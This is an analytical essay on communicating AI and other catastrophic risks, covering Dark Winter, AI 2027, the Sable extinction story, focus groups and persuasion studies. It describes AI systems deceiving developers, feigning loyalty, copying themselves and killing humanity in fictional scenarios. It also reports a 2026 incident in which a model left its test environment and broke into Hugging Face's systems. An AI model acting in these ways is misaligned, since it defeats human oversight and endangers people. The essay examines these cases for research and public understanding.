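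Reagan saw the film before the public did and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States needed a deterrent and must make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. He had said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he went ahead with the missiles in Europe. He spoke more gently about the Soviet Union from January 1984, but by then he had also learned that a NATO exercise in November might have frightened Soviet leaders. The major arms treaty came only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. The film probably affected Reagan, but "almost surely" is too strong for its effect on the Cold War.

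### Dark Winter

A scenario can also be designed for a few dozen officials instead of a hundred million viewers. In June 2001, biosecurity experts and research institutes staged Dark Winter, an exercise simulating a smallpox attack on the United States. Twelve people who held or had held senior posts acted as the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president and David Gergen as national security adviser (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002, *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*).

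The players held three meetings covering two weeks of the imagined outbreak. They watched invented television reports showing dying patients and had to decide how to use 12 million doses of vaccine in a country of 280 million people. By the thirteenth day, the scenario had reached about 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), and the vaccine was running out.

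In *Unprepared*, a history of planning for health emergencies, Lakoff says the exercise's designers examined 34 European outbreaks and based their transmission rate on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They chose that rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. O'Toole and colleagues say the players' decisions affected the course of the outbreak, but Lakoff says no decision could have averted the disaster.

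*Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Bain and Cirincione, 2006) reports an objection by Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, that each patient in the exercise infected ten others, when the historical average was three. If nobody intervenes, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection at a rate of ten, compared with 27 at a rate of three.

The exercise therefore gave little indication of how bad an attack would probably be, but some of its lessons did not depend on the transmission rate. In reality, too, the country had only about 12 million doses, and officials did not know who could order a quarantine. An exercise can expose gaps like these even if its plot is improbable. Donald Henderson, who founded the centre behind Dark Winter, had said in 1999 that an attack was unlikely but would be a catastrophe if it came. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health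 Security now says on its *Dark Winter* page that the scenario and the numbers behind it were fictional.

Dark Winter seems to have mattered because the scenario was ready when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made officials willing to listen. Pitt Med, a magazine of the University of Pittsburgh, where the organisers later worked, says that few people had heard of the exercise before then, and that most of those who had were not very alarmed. O'Toole and others briefed Vice President Dick Cheney that month, and the government ordered new vaccine within the week. The magazine credits the exercise with this quick response, but the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, and the attacks had just made every threat seem more urgent.

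Dark Winter then influenced a vaccination plan that mostly failed. Scientific American reported that the government hoped to vaccinate 10.5 million people against smallpox, partly because of mock scenarios, of which Dark Winter was the gravest. Fewer than 40,000 civilian health workers accepted the vaccine, and no attack came. The vaccine stockpile was still useful in 2022, when the United States drew on it for a newer smallpox vaccine during the mpox outbreak.

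### AI 2027

The best-known written scenario about AI is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that take over its programming and then its research. Each generation of AI helps build a more capable one. China steals one of the models, and the two countries race to develop more capable AI.

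Late in 2027 the company finds signs that its newest AI is deceiving it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and the AI pretends to be loyal until it controls enough factories and robots to do without people. It then kills everyone in 2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the other, the company slows down and builds an AI it can control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

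Kokotajlo introduced the scenario as highly uncertain and hoped it would "rhyme with reality". In 2021 he had published a forecast of AI up to 2026 that many readers thought had held up well. That forecast gave them a better reason to take the new scenario seriously than its vivid detail did.

AI 2027 reached people most AI reports do not, including Vice President J.D. Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, and others criticised the calculations behind its dates. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that its brief media attention led to much public engagement, though they did not test readers' reactions.

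The date in the title of *AI 2027* has caused its authors the most trouble. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and become superintelligent around 2034. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that the press had misreported the change, and that they had never been confident human-level AI would arrive in 2027.

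A few months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The median is the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

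*AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, shows the same pattern. During 2025, three of the forecasters moved towards the later dates that FutureSearch had given from the start. Two of them returned to earlier dates in early 2026. By August, the group judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed AI 2027 had predicted. At that pace, two years of the story would take 27 to 34 months.

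These revisions look better to someone who follows forecasts than to someone who reads only headlines, because a title is easier to remember than a median forecast. A forecaster's date should drift later as time passes without the event, so a series of delays is not in itself suspicious. Moving a date earlier requires new evidence. The authors moved their date in both directions and explained why each time, which is what a listener should want from them.

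The conjunction fallacy applies to critics of AI 2027 as well as its admirers. The chance that all of the scenario's details will come true is close to zero, and its authors do not claim otherwise. If China never steals a model, the story will have been wrong on that point, but this won't show that AI is safe. A theft would be evidence that the authors understand the race, but little evidence about how it ends.

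### The extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about added detail in predictions long before he published a scenario of his own. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asked readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. In *Burdensome Details*, he interrupted an imagined forecast about China and an arms race to ask where each detail had come from.

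*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, includes a long story about how extinction might happen. An AI called Sable hides its plans from the company that built it, copies itself to other computers, and steals money to pay people who don't know whom they are working for. It then arranges the release of a virus that causes cancer. Humanity gives Sable more and more computing power to search for cures, and it eventually becomes intelligent enough to do without people.

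Marcus thinks the book succeeds as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously. But he calls its account of how AI would actually wipe out humanity weak and unconvincing. He argues that even if an AI were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how this leads to everyone dying. In his view, people who warn of extinction underestimate humanity and know little about how wars work.

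Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events would follow their story. When pressed to say how an AI would win, they compare the situation to chess. A beginner playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but he can still predict that he will lose. They argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would likewise find ways to win that people had not thought of.

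The reply is effective against someone who concludes that no path exists because he cannot think of one. Refuting Sable's plan step by step would also settle little, because the plan is only one of many routes. But chess players start with equal forces. Stockfish would lose to a beginner if it had only a king and a pawn against a full set of pieces, so the comparison holds only if AI has enough money, machines or human helpers for its intelligence to decide the outcome.

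Defeat is also different from extinction. Many conquerors have taken over countries without killing everyone in them. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of that scenario's authors, treats what a misaligned AI would do and whether it would kill people as separate topics. The chess comparison supports the claim that people would lose control, but an argument for extinction needs a further reason, such as that the AI would want the land and energy that human life depends on.

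Listeners may call a speaker's warning vague if she doesn't describe how the catastrophe would happen, and far-fetched if she does. She can offer a story as an example, say that its details are probably wrong, and explain which parts of the argument don't depend on those details. For instance, Sable's virus could be left out without affecting the argument, but the argument does depend on the assumption that people would fail to notice Sable's plans in time.

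### An incident instead of executives' warnings

Every scenario requires listeners to accept something that hasn't happened. In the summer of 2026, Engagious, an American firm that studies how audiences react to messages, compared warnings from AI executives with an account of a real incident. It ran separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. As they listened, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a message.

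In late July, the message was that people should worry about catastrophic risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Engagious held two more sessions in August, this time presenting an incident instead of the executives. An OpenAI model had left its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

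Listeners had less need to trust anyone's motives when hearing about the incident than when hearing the executives' warnings, because it had happened to another company, which could have contradicted a false account. The incident also turned part of the story from a possibility into a fact. If leaving a test environment is one of three steps that each have a 50% chance, the chance of all three rises from 12.5% to 25% once it has happened. The remaining steps are just as uncertain as before, and a break-in at one company is far from enough evidence to conclude that humanity will end.

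The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Focus groups are usually small, and Engagious does not say how many people took part. It did not assign participants at random to the two messages, so the August groups may have been more worried to begin with. The script also changed in other ways. The later version added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better.

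News between the two rounds may also have affected participants. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reported in August that OpenAI had revealed how its agents coordinated and took over internal infrastructure weeks before they reached Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, which limits this problem, but they could have formed a general impression that AI was getting out of control.

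Engagious does not say who paid for the research. A sponsor who wanted AI regulation would have welcomed the conclusion that there is a "compelling narrative" for it. The firm also tested an optimistic script in favor of AI, and participants doubted its promises of miraculous progress in health and food production. This test did not show how people would react to a direct challenge to the account of the incident, such as the argument that the damage was limited and companies had learned from it.

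In July, participants had supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident may therefore have done more to convince people of the danger than to win their support for rules. Conservatives still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules.

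A speaker who relies on an incident has to describe it accurately. If she says that a model "escaped because it wanted to be free" when it was pursuing a task people had given it, a critic can correct her, and listeners may then doubt the rest of what she says. She also needs to keep updating her account, because companies often keep releasing details for weeks.

### Science fiction

When Engagious's participants heard about Hugging Face, they began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted this. Engagious describes their reaction as science fiction becoming "science reality", and these participants did not use the comparison to dismiss the danger.

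But Trippenbach and colleagues point out that films can also make a serious warning look like fiction. Films can mislead people who believe the warning, too. These people may expect the danger to look like a Terminator and not recognise it in a program that quietly copies passwords, or they may expect a hero to arrive in time.

Whether the association with films helps may depend on what an audience hears first. A listener who hears a speculative story first can group it with films she has seen, but if she hears about a real incident first, the films remind her that people imagined something like it decades ago. Engagious's results fit this idea, but the firm changed the incident and the mention of Hollywood together, so it could not tell which mattered.

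Fiction has sometimes led powerful viewers to put questions to experts. In June 1983, Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a break-in was possible. The general looked into it and told him a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

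## How sceptics respond to the arguments for AI risk

Some people doubt that AI could destroy humanity because they have never heard a proper argument for it, and others because they have heard one and think it fails. A clear explanation might persuade the first group, but the second needs an answer to their objection or some new evidence. Researchers can't distinguish the two groups from most surveys, because both would give the same low estimate of the risk.

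AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out several versions of the case. In one, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but never learn how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The systems are highly competent, so they gain power and steer the future away from what people want. A sceptic may think that AI will remain a tool without goals, that engineers will learn how to give it compatible goals, or that people could always switch the systems off, and each of these objections needs a separate reply.

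### Members of the public who read the case

Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of existential risks, published an early test in *Paper Summary* (2023). In the test, 500 US and Dutch residents each read a news article or watched a video about AI risk, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

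More than 90% of respondents left AI out when they listed three events that could cause extinction within a century. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that about a quarter of Americans included it in a later survey. The 2023 result may therefore mostly show people learning about the argument rather than sceptics abandoning a considered view.

The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the warnings. Some participants may have raised their estimates because the first questions made them think about the subject, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The nonprofit also did not ask them again weeks later, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted.

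AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found in 2024 that people also change their answers for no clear reason. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated the chance again.

In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. Some who lowered their estimates also said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of about 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap that large between the two groups would appear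 roughly one time in 15.

The reversal suggests that a warning which persuades people on its own may fail once critics respond. But the first round was small, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw counterarguments. The counterarguments also came without replies, whereas a speaker in a real debate could answer them. One reader suggested adding replies to see whether the result would reverse again.

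People who entered their estimates with a slider changed them more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer seem more acceptable. The answer format alone can therefore affect how many changes of mind a study reports and how worried the public appears.

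One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. This result, like Teneo's survey of arguments in favour of AI, is a reason not to judge an argument by how convincing people say it is.

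Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of control raised participants' estimates of the risk most, ahead of arguments about AI systems with bad goals. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader pointed out that this argument used 5% as an example of the chance experts put on extinction. The median participant's initial estimate was 11%, so the experts' view may have sounded reassuring.

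A longer text can change some opinions in one sitting. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects what people think of it, and found little effect. The researchers also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing.

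Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be with and without a change of opinion. The factor was about 147,000 for opinions on AI's effect on society, which is overwhelming evidence of a change, and 37 for opinions on safety testing. It was inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the extinction argument. Readers' overall views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

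The result on safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests, because participants answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading. If the later questions invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whether or not the reading had any effect. Another 718 participants read neutral texts and could have served as a control group, but the paper compares the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

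### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares presented the case for extinction risk to about 180 people at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and had collected objections beforehand. Kestin asked, for example, whether AI systems trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions.

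Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who completed anonymous surveys before and after the event. Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges, and the median jumped 20 points when the middle person moved up by one range.

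| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what one would expect if the event worked by informing people, since newcomers had more to learn and the self-described experts had presumably taken most of the arguments into account already. The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers moved further. Only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that the discussion reassured experts in general.

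However, people rated their familiarity only after the event, so their reaction to the talk might have influenced their ratings. Those who were surprised might have reported less prior knowledge than those who were unmoved. That could produce some of the pattern in the table even if prior knowledge made no difference.

The Harvard audience included few sceptics. Its members had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before it began they put the risk from AI at about 50%. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher answered a similar question with 5%. The Harvard attendees were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates.

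The people who answered both surveys may have been easier to persuade than the rest. Another 40 completed only the first, and if unimpressed listeners were more likely to leave early or ignore the second, the results would overstate how convinced the audience was. Anonymity reduces the temptation to please a speaker, but may not remove it after an hour of listening to him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems. As the speaker, Soares also had an interest in the result. They did not survey the audience again later.

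### What AI experts know and believe

Many AI researchers do not know the vocabulary used in arguments for AI risk, although they might seem more likely than the public to have considered those arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. He found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, while others expected it to become an agent that people might not be able to control.

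| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
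| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

The 77% (78% in the paper's abstract) is the share of experts who agreed that researchers should be concerned, not the share who thought catastrophe likely. If the same people answered every question, at least a fifth of them must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. Someone can hold both views, just as an engineer can think that the public exaggerates the danger of plane crashes and still want her colleagues to worry about them.

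Only 21% of respondents said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which is too low, because 37% knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

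Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that future AIs would be tools without goals (29%, compared with 41% of the others). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But worry can also lead people to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. Familiarity with the term was also only weakly related to whether experts thought catastrophic risks were overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation (a correlation of −0.23).

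People can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Half of the experts expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, far more than knew the term "instrumental convergence" well. Some sceptical comments in the survey seem to come from experts who understood the arguments and rejected them, and teaching these experts the vocabulary would not answer their objections. One said that present language models have no motives or objectives, and another complained that the text they had read extrapolated naively from a graph.

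Field randomly assigned the experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, written by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED magazine article about preventing misuse of AI, which didn't mention general intelligence or extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but no warning clearly changed their beliefs.

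This study was better designed than most because it had a control group. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results do suggest that a single short reading is unlikely to change experts' minds dramatically.

Nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not take part, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. Most of the safety researchers in his sample also came from the fellowship that funded the survey. AI Impacts ran a separate and much larger survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read its questions and declined to take part because he thought many took a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, such surveys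 make experts look more worried than they are.

### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

The clearest evidence that people can understand the arguments for AI risk and still reject them comes from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in relevant subjects, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions.

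In 2023, sceptics and people worried about AI risk spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to one another. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates credited new attention to AI from policymakers and the public, not the sceptics' arguments.

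The sceptics and the worried participants could each summarise the other side's arguments well, so ignorance can't explain why the sceptics kept their views. The two sides started from different assumptions about how the world works. Sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants pointed out that many large mammals had died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

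The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The median sceptic put the chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% for the worried participants. Some sceptics also regarded a 1% risk of catastrophe as high. A campaigner may therefore do better to discuss what a 1% risk would justify than to spend weeks trying to raise someone's estimate to 20%.

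The same evidence can leave two people looking further apart even when both respond to it equally. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried person puts it at 25%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe will happen as if it will not. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should rise to about 1% and the worried person to about 77%. Both have multiplied their odds by ten, but the gap between their estimates has grown from about 25 percentage points to 76.

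Sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between sceptics and the more concerned participants.

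Josh Rosenberg and his colleagues have since published the project in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked predictions from a larger 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

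They did less well on AI. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, superforecasters more than experts. This is a reason for sceptics to reconsider their timing, but it isn't evidence that powerful AI would kill people.

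Nobody appears to have questioned the 22 participants again since the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' systems. Their answers would show whether sceptics who asked for demonstrations in 2023 changed their minds after seeing something close to a demonstration.

### Briefing members of parliament

Politicians are usually much less familiar with the arguments than those forecasters were. ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing UK parliamentarians in late 2024. García Martínez, who led many of the meetings, estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots.

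Some doubts rested on assumptions that nobody had questioned. One parliamentarian thought that a company's board would stop it from building a dangerous system. Asking whether boards always prevent harm may be enough to make someone with that view reconsider, but it would probably do little to persuade a forecaster who had spent 80 hours on the arguments.

ControlAI asks the people it briefs to support a public statement, and at first about one in three did. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that it had held 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that the campaign had 125 supporters by May, and that about 48.5% of those who had not backed it before their meeting later did.

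These accounts come from interested parties. García Martínez works for ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and they argue that donors should give ControlAI more money. They found that ControlAI had recruited supporters faster than most of the eight other British campaigns they chose for comparison, but the speed of recruitment doesn't show how firmly anyone believes the argument.

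A public signature is still better evidence than a compliment. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, and so pays attention to what they do afterwards. Staff and members had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but some people did.

But people can sign ControlAI's statement without thinking extinction is likely, as they can with the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban. The statement notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk a global priority. It adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

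The signature rates also cover only parliamentarians who accepted a meeting, so any who ignored the email because they thought the subject absurd would not lower the rate. As the campaign grew, supporters began introducing colleagues, and García Martínez says that members found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. The rise from a third to nearly half may therefore be due more to colleagues' example than to a better argument. García Martínez also mentions outside causes, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and visible progress in AI.

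ControlAI begins its case to parliamentarians with the names of well-known experts, although expert opinion was the least effective argument in AI Impacts' survey. Parliamentarians may react differently because they see a list of eminent people rather than a probability lower than their own guess. They also have to defend their position in public, and citing a Nobel laureate is easier than explaining how an AI might seek power.

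After one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez began bringing up possible actions earlier. A study of 1,200 Americans for an Oxford master's dissertation supports this approach. According to *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, persuading people that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for their support than frightening them.

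Support has led to parliamentary activity but not yet to a law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill against superintelligence, drafted by ControlAI. Such bills from individual members rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Voting against their own party would test MPs' conviction more than signing does.

Lawmakers who are anxious about AI do not necessarily share the worries of the people who brief them. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), a press account, describes an April meeting where members of a US House subcommittee discussed their fears about AI. The conversation turned to existential danger, but members also raised concerns about civil servants putting sensitive data into chatbots, AI-made pornography and military systems refusing to carry out lethal orders.

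ControlAI could test its briefings at little extra cost. It cannot meet everyone at once, so it could choose at random which parliamentarians to approach this year and which next year. It could then compare what everyone in the two groups said and did in parliament, including those who declined to meet. Members talk to one another, so some of the effect would spread to those still waiting and make the briefings look less effective than they were. Even so, the comparison would show far more about the briefings' effect than a count of signatures does, and ControlAI could repeat it a year later to see whether the effect had lasted.
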